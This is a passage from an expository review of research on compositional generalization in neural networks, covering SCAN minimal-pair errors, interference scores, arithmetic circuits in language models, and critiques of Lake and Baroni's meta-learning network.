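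The best model got 94.5% right, which leaves about 4,240 errors. If these came from 424 frames that failed with all ten verbs, no pair would split, and the network would have trouble with certain frames. If every error fell in a different frame, about 38,000 pairs would split. That count would be the same whether the errors were scattered over the ten verbs or one verb failed in 55% of its commands. Patel and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, which would be the same in all three cases.

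## Third view: the errors follow the network's own organization

"Walk" and "run" are interchangeable in SCAN, but a trained network represents them as two different vectors, and these vectors are its only input for the two words. An error that looks random in terms of words and rules could therefore be regular in terms of vectors. Someone who examined the vectors might then be able to predict which commands the network will get wrong.

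In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failures from the parts of an input alone, on SCAN and on language models. They wanted to help developers find a model's weak points without writing and running every possible test.

### Superposition and interference

Researchers often describe a network's vectors as sums of features. Each feature, such as the presence of "jump" in a command, has its own direction, and the network adds the directions of all the features that apply. A space of 8 dimensions has room for only 8 directions at right angles to each other, so a network with more features than dimensions has to place some of the features' directions closer together, which is called superposition.

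Directions that are close together interfere with each other. Suppose the unit vectors for "jump" and "run" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and a command contains "run" but not "jump". If a later layer detects "jump" by measuring how far the command's vector extends in the "jump" direction, it gets 0.6 instead of 0. If the command contains both words, the layer gets 1.6 for each instead of 1.

A better readout can correct for the overlap. If only a few features are present at once and the vectors contain no noise, it can recover those features exactly, even when there are far more features than dimensions. But the correction amplifies any noise. For two features with similarity c, the typical error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.25 for a similarity of 0.6 and 2.3 for 0.9.

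Lu and colleagues assume that real networks have noisy vectors and imperfect readouts, so they expect more failures where the features of an input overlap more. The mathematical results they cite guarantee accurate recovery when overlap is low, but don't imply that recovery fails when overlap is high.

### The interference score

For an input whose n parts have the vectors a₁ to aₙ, the score is

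interference = max over i of (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over all j other than i

In other words, one adds up each word's similarities to all the other words, ignoring signs, then takes the largest total and divides it by the number of words. Here is an example with invented similarities for the words in Dessì and Baroni's first minimal pair:

| | jump | left | after |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.1 | | |
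| after | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| walk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| run | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In "jump left after walk", the largest total is 0.4 (for "jump" and for "after"), so the score is 0.4/4 = 0.10. In "jump left after run", "jump" totals 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the score is 0.9/4 = 0.225. A network with these vectors should be more likely to fail on the "run" command, where "jump" is the word most exposed to interference. That would fit the missing jump, but nobody has measured the similarities in Dessì and Baroni's network. Lu and colleagues draw a similar pair of commands, one with "run" and one with "jump", but only as a hypothetical illustration.

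On SCAN, the score counts each distinct word in a command once and ignores word order. "Jump left after walk" and "walk left after jump" therefore always get the same score. The 20,910 commands contain only 1,622 different sets of words, so on average about 13 commands share a score. If a network fails only some of the commands that share a score, the score can't account for the difference.

### Results on SCAN

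Lu and colleagues trained transformers with vectors of 8, 12, 32 or 64 numbers on 4%, 8%, 16%, 32%, 64% or 80% of the commands. They kept the number of training examples at 100,000 by repeating commands. They tested on the remaining commands, which is a version of the random split. For each word, they averaged the network's internal vectors over the training commands containing it.

They then ranked the test commands from highest to lowest score and checked whether the failures came near the top. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of failures among the commands checked so far, averaged while working down the list. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives the network's overall failure rate. The table shows six of the settings.

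| Vector size | Commands in training | Accuracy | Correlation of score with correctness | Ranking measure (random ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4% | 70.3% | −0.283 | 0.459 (0.297) |
| 64 | 4% | 79.2% | −0.219 | 0.319 (0.209) |
| 8 | 8% | 46.8% | −0.121 | 0.572 (0.532) |
| 8 | 16% | 76.7% | −0.075 | 0.257 (0.234) |
| 64 | 16% | 98.5% | −0.139 | 0.076 (0.015) |
| 8 | 32% | 95.0% | −0.140 | 0.089 (0.051) |

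The ranking beat chance in all 11 settings for which this test was reported (p < 0.001 in each). Networks that got almost everything right or almost everything wrong were left out because they leave too little to predict.

The effect is reliable but small. Across the 13 settings in which Lu and colleagues compare predictors, the correlation ranges from −0.045 to −0.283, so the score accounts for between 0.2% and 8% of the variation in correctness. At the strongest correlation, if the scores are roughly normally distributed, someone could use the score to tell a random failed command from a random successful one about two times in three.

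A shortage of dimensions probably doesn't explain the overlap either. SCAN has 13 words, so a network with 64 dimensions could put them all at right angles to one another, yet the score worked there too. Lu and colleagues observed that after training on few commands, the words clustered by function, with actions in one group and modifiers in another. The overlap may therefore reflect what the network has learned about the words more than a lack of dimensions.

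Similar vectors can also help. In Patel and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose as the vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs. The two findings are compatible if similarity helps a network extend a rule from one verb to another but hurts when the network has to keep the two verbs apart in a single command, effects that the score does not separate.

### Controls

Longer commands are generally harder, so the score might only be measuring length. Lu and colleagues therefore compared commands with the same number of distinct words and found that the relationship generally held. It was weaker for two-word commands, where many errors had a simpler form, such as three jumps for "jump twice".

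They also checked how often the words in a command appeared in training, and how often they appeared together. The interference score correlated more strongly with correctness than either measure did in 11 of the 13 settings.

The control most relevant to minimal pairs varied only the seed. Lu and colleagues trained many networks on the same commands and kept 75 with accuracy below 99%. They compared each network's own interference ranking with the rankings from the other 74. If the seed made no difference to what the score captures, a network's own ranking would on average come 38th from the worst. It came 42nd (p = 0.008), ahead of about 55% of the other networks' rankings.

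SCAN treats "walk" and "run" symmetrically, so apart from chance differences in the training sample, only information specific to a network can predict which of the two it will fail on. The seed experiment shows that the score contains only a little of this information.

### Questions with two steps

Lu and colleagues tested the idea on a real language model with questions such as "In what year was the author of *1984* born?" Answering requires identifying the author and then finding the author's birth year. They kept only questions where Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, could answer each step separately. The model still failed 78.4% of the combined questions.

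They calculated the score from the model's vectors for the two separate steps, without showing the model the combined question. When they grouped the questions by score, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.855, so the score accounts for 73% of the variation between group averages. For individual questions, the correlation was only −0.210, and the score accounts for about 4% of the variation. The group correlation is stronger because averaging removes most of the scatter. It shows that accuracy falls quite steadily as interference rises, but it greatly overstates how well the score predicts the outcome of a single question.

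The model's vectors form clusters by type of prompt, and the result also depends on subtracting each cluster's average before calculating similarities. Without this step, the correlation for individual questions was +0.178, whereas Lu and colleagues had predicted a negative one. They explain that the clusters differ in both typical score and typical accuracy, which hides the negative relationship within each cluster. This seems right, since the relationship does appear within individual clusters. They identified the clusters by eye for this model, but an automatic method gave similar correlations for two others, −0.146 for OLMo-7B and −0.207 for Qwen2.5-14B.

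The score also predicted which facts Llama-3.2-3B would fail to recall in other languages. Correlations ranged from −0.081 for Chinese to −0.288 for Dutch.

### Predicting the accuracy of whole networks and splits

Other predictors are better at explaining differences in average accuracy, but they don't identify the commands that fail. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measured how consistently a network combines its own vectors. If it has a general rule for "twice", a single operation should turn its vector for "jump" into its vector for "jump twice", and do the same for "walk" and "look". An and Du train such an operation T for each modifier and calculate

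homomorphism error = average of ‖T(vector of "X") − vector of "X twice"‖²

The experiments used small transformers and a simplified version of SCAN. Up to 15 meaningless words were inserted into the training commands to make learning harder. As the number of these words rose from 0 to 15, accuracy on longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%, and homomorphism error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. In a curve fitted to these results, homomorphism error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73).

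This close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the meaningless words affected both quantities. Anything that changed steadily with their number would have fitted well, and accuracy varied by only about five points. An and Du's other experiment is better evidence of a causal link. When they added a penalty for homomorphism error to the training objective, accuracy improved (p = 0.023).

However, the version of the measure used for the penalty can give an error of zero even in a network that composes badly. An and Du compute the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and the learned operation receives those same two vectors as input. An operation that simply averaged them would have zero error in any network, so it is unclear what the penalty changed.

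Compound divergence, from Keysers and colleagues, describes a split instead of a network. It measures how much the combinations of rules in the test set differ from those in training. If combination k makes up a share pₖ of the training set and qₖ of the test set, then

compound divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^0.1 × qₖ^0.9

Because the exponent on pₖ is small, the divergence depends much more on whether a combination occurs in training than on how often. If two combinations are equally common in training but appear in the test in a ratio of 9 to 1, the divergence is only 0.03. If one of them never occurs in training and makes up half of the test, the divergence is 0.46.

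On CFQ, a set of 239,357 English questions paired with database queries, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, compared with 11–22% for differences in length. It also predicted accuracy well on SCAN, where accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2.

But even if compound divergence were adapted to individual commands, it would give "jump left after walk" and "jump left after run" the same score, because "walk" and "run" occur in the same combinations in training.

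Keysers and colleagues also compared the errors of three network designs on one CFQ split and found that 68% were on the same questions. Each network got roughly two thirds of the questions wrong. If they had failed independently, about 45% of any network's errors would have been on questions the other two also got wrong. Some questions must therefore be harder for all three designs. The most common error was to leave out a clause, and the wrong outputs were about 20% too short. Dessì and Baroni's examples, a missing jump and a sequence that ends early, are similar errors.

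### Wrong verbs and wrong structures

Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022), in *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, also looked for regularities in the wrong answers that transformers gave on the jump split. In a wrong-verb error, the network produces the right pattern but with a familiar action in place of JUMP, for example LTURN WALK LTURN WALK for "jump left twice". In a wrong-structure error, the pattern is wrong. The table shows each kind as a percentage of all test commands, with standard deviations in brackets.

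| Network | Wrong structure | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 73.8 (21.2) | 23.0 (19.7) |
| With extra verbs | 35.8 (17.4) | 0.5 (0.7) |
| With extra verbs and a penalty for reusing outputs | 25.9 (23.0) | 0.2 (0.2) |

The extra verbs were copies of the original ones with new names, such as "run0" for RUN0. The penalty discouraged the network from giving the same output for two different commands. With these changes, wrong-verb errors almost disappeared, but wrong-structure errors remained common. The two kinds of error therefore probably have different causes, and a count of right and wrong answers combines them.

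Jiang and colleagues also found that for 79.8% of the test commands, the plain transformer repeated an output from training that did not contain JUMP. Such errors are far from random, since one can guess a good deal about the wrong answer before seeing it.

Dessì and Baroni's examples may fit this pattern. RUN LTURN, the presumed output for "jump left after run", is the correct output for "turn left after run", a training command. For "walk around right", stopping after three rounds gives the output for "walk right thrice", also a training command. The second match is weak evidence because every shortened version of that sequence is the correct output for some training command. The matches also don't explain why the network fell back on a familiar sequence for one verb and not for the other.

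### Arithmetic as many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) proposed, in effect, a much finer-grained version of the partial-rules hypothesis for arithmetic in language models. They looked inside Llama3-8B as it answered problems like "226 − 68 =" and found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for good performance.

Most of these neurons respond to a narrow numerical pattern. For example, one activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the two numbers are equal. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such patterns. The model gives the answer that receives the most support overall, a method they call a "bag of heuristics".

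With such a method, a model can easily solve one problem and fail on another that looks equally hard. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps with 226 − 68 = 158 but not with 226 − 78 = 148, although pencil-and-paper subtraction takes the same steps for both.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether errors come from missing heuristics by comparing 50 problems that the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more heuristics that should have applied to them, but those heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less total support. So even in this fine-grained version, a missing rule is not the usual cause of an error. The difference in support was small and came from only 100 problems, which is too little to predict individual errors confidently.

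Later work found more order in the same kind of model. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one example, they ran the model on 347 + 231 but gave the units group the activity it has for 261 + 512 = 773. This changed the answer from 578 to 573. Such interventions changed only the intended digit in 7.5% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the model, the operation and the digit. The main experiments avoided problems with carrying, where the digits are no longer independent.

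*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a single procedure for all sums, in which the model GPT-J represents each number as a point on a helix, combines the two helices into one for the sum, and reads the answer from it. These accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to results ending in 8, for example, could count as both a narrow heuristic and part of the units group.

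*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports the closest thing to a minimal-pair experiment in this literature. Three Llama models were given the same calculation as an equation, Python code and a word problem. The format greatly affected accuracy on multiplication, where Llama-3-8B got 75.4% right as equations, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems.

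They then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. From the successful run, they copied the activity of about 50 neurons per layer, all important in every format, into the failed run. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same mechanism in all formats and fails when that mechanism is in the wrong state.

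This repair doesn't show where the failure began. The copied activity came from neurons in the later half of the network, where the answer is being formed, so it may already have contained the correct answer. The neurons themselves could have been working correctly on bad input from earlier layers. The same repair would not work on SCAN's minimal pairs, because "walk" and "run" commands have different correct outputs.

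### Systematic vectors that still interfere

A network can have systematic internal structure and still suffer from interference. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks bind each element of an input to its position. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" would be bound to the role of subject and "dogs" to that of object. They replaced a network's own vectors with vectors built by a formula:

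vector = W × (Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for an element, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. W and b adjust the result to the network's coordinates. The replacement hardly changed the behaviour of small networks trained on lists or of seven large language models. The formula also worked for combinations it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as a subject.

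One can recover every element exactly from such a vector if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If they aren't, the elements can leak into each other's roles, much as overlapping features do in Lu and colleagues' account. A network could therefore build its vectors by a general rule and still lose a jump in some commands, which would be a concrete form of the interference that remained possible under the first view. However, the small networks that McCoy and colleagues use as their main example reverse lists with 100% accuracy, so they provide little evidence about a network that fails on a third of its test commands.

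### Testing the predictors on minimal pairs

None of these studies tested its predictor on minimal pairs like those of 2019. The interference score is the best candidate for such a test, because it can differ between two commands with the same length and structure. Among pairs in which a network gets one command right and the other wrong, the test would count how often the failed command has the higher score. This would control for length and structure more strictly than Lu and colleagues could. By chance, the failed command would have the higher score in half of the pairs. With 750 such pairs, a rate of 55% would be hard to explain by chance, provided the analysis accounts for the many pairs that share words.

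The score also implies that if a network's vector for "run" is close to its vector for "jump", "run" should cause errors in most of the frames that contain "jump", not just a few. In most split pairs, "run" would fail and "walk" would succeed, so the error profile would show a higher share for "run". Dessì and Baroni's profile was roughly flat. Unless averaging over seeds hid differences, any such effect is modest, and most of the split pairs would need another explanation.

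## Whether training a network to compose removes the errors

The networks discussed so far trained on one language, and any ability to compose was a by-product of fitting its examples. Researchers can also train a network directly to compose, by giving it a new small language at every step and a new word to use in combinations. If the SCAN errors arose because the training data did not favour learning general rules, this training should remove them. But if such networks can't represent composition rules at all, similar errors should return as soon as a test departs from the training tasks.

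### How MLC works

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) uses a method called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). It builds on the method that *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (Lake, 2019) used to solve several of the SCAN splits. MLC trains an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 episodes. Each episode has its own small language with four colour words and three function words, which repeat or rearrange the colours around them. The network receives 14 study examples from the language and must infer the outputs for new queries.

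Lake and Baroni print one complete episode in the supplement to their paper. The words "dax", "fep", "blicket" and "gazzer" mean YELLOW, RED, PINK and GREEN, and the examples show each of them alone. The function words work like this:

| Word | Rule | Study examples |
|---|---|---|
| wif | "X wif": X three times | "dax wif" → YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW |
| zup | "X zup Y": X, then Y, then X | "fep zup dax" → RED YELLOW RED |
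| kiki | "X kiki Y": Y, then X | "dax kiki blicket" → PINK YELLOW |

"Gazzer" has the same role as "jump", since no study example combines it with anything. One query is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". "Gazzer zup fep" gives GREEN RED GREEN, and "dax wif" gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. "Kiki" puts the second part first, so the answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN RED GREEN. This query is longer than any study example, since those have at most five words and four colours. But the study examples do show how to group the words. One of them, "fep zup dax kiki blicket", gives PINK RED YELLOW RED, so "zup" joins only the two words next to it.

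The network receives the query and all the study examples as one input. Its weights stay fixed during testing, so it has to infer the new language from those examples. Memorizing word meanings doesn't help, because "dax" may mean "yellow" in one episode and "three times" in another.

For SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right" in each training set's commands from one episode to the next. Each episode included ten study examples from which the network could infer the current meanings. In testing, the words had their normal meanings.

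### Results on SCAN and on new languages

The table gives mean accuracy over five runs. Both columns are for transformers of about the same size.

| SCAN split | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.7% | 99.78% |
| Around-right | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| Opposite-right | 0% | 99.94% |

An accuracy of 99.78% on the jump split leaves about 17 errors among the 7,706 test commands. Each command belongs to at most two of the 5,292 pairs that differ only in a familiar verb, so the network could get one command right and the other wrong in no more than about 34 pairs. A network with Dessì and Baroni's accuracy, and errors unrelated to one another, would do so in about 2,256. On SCAN, then, training a network to compose removes nearly all of the errors.

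This is good evidence for the second view, with one reservation. The shuffling can swap "jump" with "walk", so the network sees "jump" in long commands during training, which the original split was designed to prevent. Lake and Baroni also had to decide which words could be swapped. Zhou and colleagues' copied vocabulary had a similar effect without requiring that decision, but it raised around-right accuracy only to 95.5%. MLC still got every command wrong on the split that requires longer action sequences than any in training.

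On the new languages, the best of ten runs answered all ten queries correctly when it gave its most probable answer. A typical run got 92.9% right, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points between runs. Lake and Baroni also tested networks on 26 function rules that had never occurred in training, such as one that turns X and Y into Y Y Y X Y Y X Y. Their best networks applied these with over 99% accuracy. Memorizing particular rules would not easily explain this result, although the test queries applied each new rule only to single colour words and never nested it inside another rule.

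### How people do on the same task

The human results come from an experiment that Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) had already reported in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*. They recruited 30 people online and kept 25 who passed attention checks. Participants learned the functions one at a time, from two examples each, then answered queries that combined them. The study examples stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them.

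People got 88.0% of the queries right for the repeating function, 83.3% for the surrounding one and 86.4% for the reversing one. They got 76.0% right for queries that combined functions and 72.5% for those with the longest outputs. Standard recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never got more than 2.5% right. In *Compositional generalization in artificial neural networks and humans*, slides on the same work, Baroni writes that people "are not perfect composers either".

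Two kinds of human error stood out. In one-to-one translation, a person replaces each word with exactly one colour, as if the language had no function words, so "gazzer wif" might become GREEN BLUE instead of GREEN GREEN GREEN. In iconic concatenation, as Lake and colleagues call it, a person keeps the colours in the order of the words, answering GREEN YELLOW to "gazzer kiki dax", where the rule reverses them.

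These errors are systematic because someone who knows the bias can predict the wrong answer. The biases also appear when people have no examples to learn from. When 29 other participants guessed the meanings of seven made-up instructions, 17 gave answers consistent with one-to-one translation, iconic concatenation and a third bias, mutual exclusivity, which is the assumption that different words have different meanings.

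But the two patterns account for fewer than half of the human errors. According to the guide to Lake's published code, *Meta-Learning for Compositionality (MLC) for modeling human behavior*, one-to-one translation accounts for 10 of 41 errors, and iconic concatenation for 7 of the 30 errors that involved the reversing function. At least 24 of the 41 therefore fit neither pattern. Some of those may follow other regular patterns, but these counts alone do not show that human errors are mostly systematic.

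MLC's errors resemble people's in part because Lake and Baroni trained it to make them. In the main version, they gave 20% of the training queries deliberately wrong targets, either one-to-one translations or outputs with the arguments of some functions swapped. When they sampled answers from this network instead of taking the most probable one, it got 82.4% right, compared with 80.7% for people. One-to-one translations made up 56.3% of its errors and 24.4% of people's. A conventional program with the correct grammar and the same biases built in predicted people's answers as well as MLC did.

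The network also imitated people only on what it had practised. Lake and Baroni ran a further experiment on how firmly people hold to mutual exclusivity. People relaxed it when they saw counterexamples, and followed it in 68.2% of their answers. The network, which had no training on this experiment, followed it in 98.0%. After training on these people's answers, the network followed it in 68.6%. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that networks that learned to learn resembled people in another way, doing better when trials of the same type came in blocks.

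### Two re-tests, two networks

Lake and Baroni trained and published more than one version of their network. Woydt and colleagues tested the main version, whose training included human errors. Goodale and Mascarenhas mostly tested a version trained only on correct answers, because Lake and Baroni's results for it were the most systematic.

Woydt and colleagues put each query from 200 test episodes to the network ten times, and on the three worst episodes it answered correctly 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. If they sampled the answers, as Lake and Baroni had done for the comparison with people, even a network that had learned its training targets perfectly would get only about 80% right, because those targets include deliberate errors. The deliberate errors can't explain a score of 41%, but the network may have learned to produce some of the variation between its answers. Average accuracy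 was much higher in Lake and Baroni's own test on episodes of the same kind, at 95.3% for the network's most probable answers.

Woydt and colleagues also question how new the test episodes were. If the names of words and colours are ignored, 179 of the 200 episodes used a set of three function rules that had already occurred together in training. A network could therefore do well by recognizing familiar sets of rules and looking up which word went with which colour or rule. The 26 new rules suggest that this isn't the full explanation, but they don't show that the network can nest unfamiliar rules.

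### Consistent failures

Some of the failures in the re-tests are as predictable as those of a person who always translates one to one. The clearest examples involve repetition. All the rules in MLC's training produced between two and eight colours. Goodale and Mascarenhas took the language from the human experiment and changed "three times" to other numbers. The network learned to repeat a colour between two and eight times. Its accuracy fell as the number rose, in line with the increasing rarity of longer rules in training. It failed at nine and also at one, where it only had to return the colour unchanged.

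Limited memory might explain the failure at nine but not the failure at one. When the rule behind an answer lay outside the range, the network couldn't even copy that answer from its study examples.

They then trained new networks on other mixtures of rules. One was trained on shorter and longer rules but none that produce four colours, and it couldn't reliably learn "four times". Another was trained on all lengths equally often and had trouble generalizing at all. This second result is harder to explain, since even coverage seems like better training.

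Lake and Baroni had already stated that MLC does not extend to episodes unlike those in training. All 26 of their new rules had eight items, a length covered in training. So the network can learn a new rule that resembles those it was trained on, but fails at a simpler rule unlike them. Its vocabulary is also fixed at eight words and six colours, so it cannot take in a ninth word.

In episode 133, the worst of Woydt and colleagues' three, the network made another consistent error. One function word meant "twice" and another "thrice", and the network regularly treated "twice" as "thrice". The only study example with "twice" applied both words to a colour and gave six discs. If both words had meant "thrice", there would have been nine, so the example contradicts the network's reading. Neither kind of deliberate error in its training would produce this confusion. Woydt and colleagues attribute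 it to the network answering in one go, without checking a guessed rule against the examples.

The 100 strings that Goodale and Mascarenhas tried also include many consistent failures. They kept the study examples from the human experiment and used Lake and Baroni's own code to generate new complex queries at random. They then tested every query with all possible assignments of words and colours:

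| Result across assignments | Number of strings |
|---|---|
| Always correct | 51 |
| Sometimes correct | 24 |
| Never correct | 25 |

Each string here acts as a frame that the assignments fill with interchangeable words. For 76 of the 100 frames, the network either succeeded with every filling or failed with every filling. A failure that doesn't depend on the words suggests that the network can't handle something about the string's structure. The 25 frames that always failed produce no split pairs, and by the standard used for SCAN, they are a sign of missing rules or of rules that don't combine.

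### Erratic failures

The other 24 strings do produce split pairs. The network answered correctly with some words and colours and incorrectly with others, although the structure, rules and study examples were otherwise the same.

Goodale and Mascarenhas analyse in detail one string that the network got wrong, "c1 surround ch after ch thrice". Here ch stands for the colour word that the study examples show only by itself, and c1 for one that they combine with function words. In the language above, the string could be "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", and the right answer would be GREEN GREEN GREEN YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. In the same languages, the network had correctly answered "ch surround ch after ch thrice". Only the first word differs, and the network failed with c1 even though the examples illustrate it better than ch. Goodale and Mascarenhas liken this to a person who understands "Ann introduced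 Bill to Claire" but is stumped by "Dan introduced Claire to Anne".

The comparison is uneven because the original string, "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", only tests whether the network produces the right colour the right number of times. The correct answer is six greens, and a network would still give it if it ignored the reversal in "kiki" or grouped the words wrongly as "gazzer zup (gazzer kiki gazzer wif)". Replacing the first "gazzer" with "dax" makes the order matter, so it could reveal a mistake the network was already making.

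Lake and Baroni's query "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif" is a better comparison because grouping its words wrongly gives a wrong answer. The network presumably answered it correctly, since Goodale and Mascarenhas chose that network for its reported perfect score. If so, it could group the words correctly in a string of this form, and its trouble with "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif" needs another explanation.

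The table shows how often each answer to that string occurred among 4,320 assignments of words and colours, first with the study examples in one fixed order and then with the order shuffled.

| Answer to "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif" | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46.1% | 64.5% |
| Fits the grouping "dax zup (gazzer kiki gazzer wif)" | 24.2% | 21.6% |
| Both yellows at the very end, which fits no grouping | 29.7% | 13.8% |

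All but three of the wrong answers were one of two answers, so someone who knew that the network was about to fail could guess its answer about half the time. One of these, the wrong grouping, is a mistake a person might make, although the study examples rule it out. Goodale and Mascarenhas allow for this mistake by putting accuracy at "at most" 70% with the fixed order and 86% with the shuffled one. The failures are still erratic, because changing the colours was enough to move the network from the right answer to either of the wrong ones.

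Accuracy depended heavily on which colour was held out, that is, which one ch stood for:

| Held-out colour | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Green | 62% | 73% |

This is the closest parallel in the MLC literature to the SCAN verbs "walk" and "run". The training episodes paired words with colours at random, so green and yellow were as interchangeable as the two verbs. Yet the network was right nearly four times as often with green as with yellow. As with the verbs, the cause must lie in this network's random starting values or in chance differences among its training episodes. Another run might have trouble with a different colour, such as blue, but Goodale and Mascarenhas don't report the comparison for other runs.

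But the network's higher error rate on yellow is itself a regularity. Someone who knew only the language couldn't predict it, because all colours behave alike there, but someone who had tested this particular network could use it to predict many of its failures. This is what we would expect on the third view. The percentages count only fully correct answers, so they don't show whether yellow led to more wrong groupings or more answers that fit no grouping.

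The order of the study examples should not matter either, since the network saw them in shuffled order throughout its training. Shuffling them in the test raised accuracy by 18 points, though the fixed order may have been an unlucky one. Lake had suggested this check to Goodale and Mascarenhas, who take the result as a further sign of fragility. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, had a similar weakness. When Lake and Baroni gave it the same task in 2023, it got 58% right with the examples and queries sorted by length and 14% with both in random order. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a language model can do this task today.

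Woydt and colleagues also found that colour could affect how the network grouped words. For another episode, they wrote their own queries of the form "A around B C twice". The network nearly always applied "around" to both words after it, although the grammar applies it only to the first. But with one combination of colours, it gave the intended answer in six out of ten attempts. In episode 133, some of its wrong answers fitted one grouping and some fitted another.

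### The defence from competence and performance

One can defend MLC by arguing that a network only needs to be as reliable as people, who make errors of performance even when their competence is intact. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of someone who stumbles over a sentence about Bill because of a bad experience with a man with that name.

They reply first that this defence doesn't fit the version they tested. Lake and Baroni presented the networks that make human-like errors as models of how people perform, but at points they imply that the version trained on correct answers is a model of competence. Its failures then can't be explained as imitations of human slips. This reply is convincing for the network with the weakness for yellow, but less so for the one that Woydt and colleagues tested.

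Their other reply is that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why minds come with whole families of abilities, and matching human scores doesn't explain this, least of all if the network trained on the same kind of task and on human-like errors. That is true, but it doesn't help decide whether the errors are unsystematic, because a network could have a perfectly general rule and still leave Fodor and Pylyshyn's question unanswered.

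Nobody has tested people on the 100 new strings or the rule "repeat once", which leaves an important gap in the evidence about the errors. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail as the network did, and think that supporters of MLC should do the testing. They are very probably right about "repeat once", and about "four times" for someone who has seen three and five. It is less clear that they are right about the strings, because people got 24% of the complex queries wrong with the examples in view and would certainly fail some of the new ones.

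The existing experiment can't show whether people's failures would depend on colour, because each participant saw only one assignment of words and colours and answered each query once. To compare people with the network, an experimenter would give the same person the same string several times, with the colours changed and other tasks in between. If the person knew the rule and only slipped occasionally, mistakes should be no more common with one colour than another, and most should disappear when the person tries the same item again.

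Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply to either critique, although Goodale and Mascarenhas first circulated theirs in 2023. Lake's known response is the suggestion about shuffling. A later review, *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024; last revised August 2025), still lists systematic generalization among the problems that this kind of training addresses.

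### A circuit that composes

A claim about competence is easier to assess if we can see how the network gets its answers. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, showed how a transformer even smaller than Lake and Baroni's does so, with two encoder and two decoder layers. They trained it on 10,000 episodes much like those of MLC, and it reached 98% accuracy on 2,000 new ones.

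In one of their examples, A means red and B means blue, and the network sees that "A S B" gives blue red. It then has to answer "B S A". The parts of the network that matter are attention heads, each of which moves information from some positions in the input to others. They work in this order:

1. In the study examples, each letter picks up its position in the question. A gets "third" and B gets "first".
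2. Each colour picks up the position of its letter, so red now carries "third" and blue carries "first".
3. Each colour in the output of the function example looks back to where its letter stood in "A S B". Blue came from the third position and red from the first, so the rule for S becomes "third, then first".
4. The decoder reads this rule one step at a time, and begins with "third".
5. The last head looks for the colour that carries "third" in the question, finds red and writes it. The next step gives blue, so the answer is red blue.

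This is a composition rule in the ordinary sense. The network turns the example into a pattern of positions that would be the same for green and yellow, and it combines the rule with meanings that it has to look up separately. This result makes it hard to maintain the strong version of the first view, that networks of this type can't learn such rules.

Tang and colleagues support their account with interventions. When they removed the heads that pass on positions, the information about position disappeared from the later steps. When they swapped only the positions that A and B passed on, the last head attended to blue instead of red, as their account predicts. The swap did not completely change the network's written answers, because several heads perform each function and the swap did not affect all of them.

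The circuit could still produce errors like those in the re-tests. A rule that works on positions applies equally well to every colour only if each colour's vector encodes its position equally well, and in a trained network some vectors may encode it better than others. Tang and colleagues don't analyse the 2% of episodes that their network failed.

Their questions also apply a single function, whereas the strings in the re-tests nest several. Nested strings can repeat a word. In "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", "gazzer" appears twice, so under this scheme green would have to carry two positions at once. In "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif", which the network presumably answered correctly, every colour word appears once. Confusing the two positions might explain why the network misplaced the yellows in the first string but not the second, but nobody has traced the heads of the network that Goodale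 and Mascarenhas tested.

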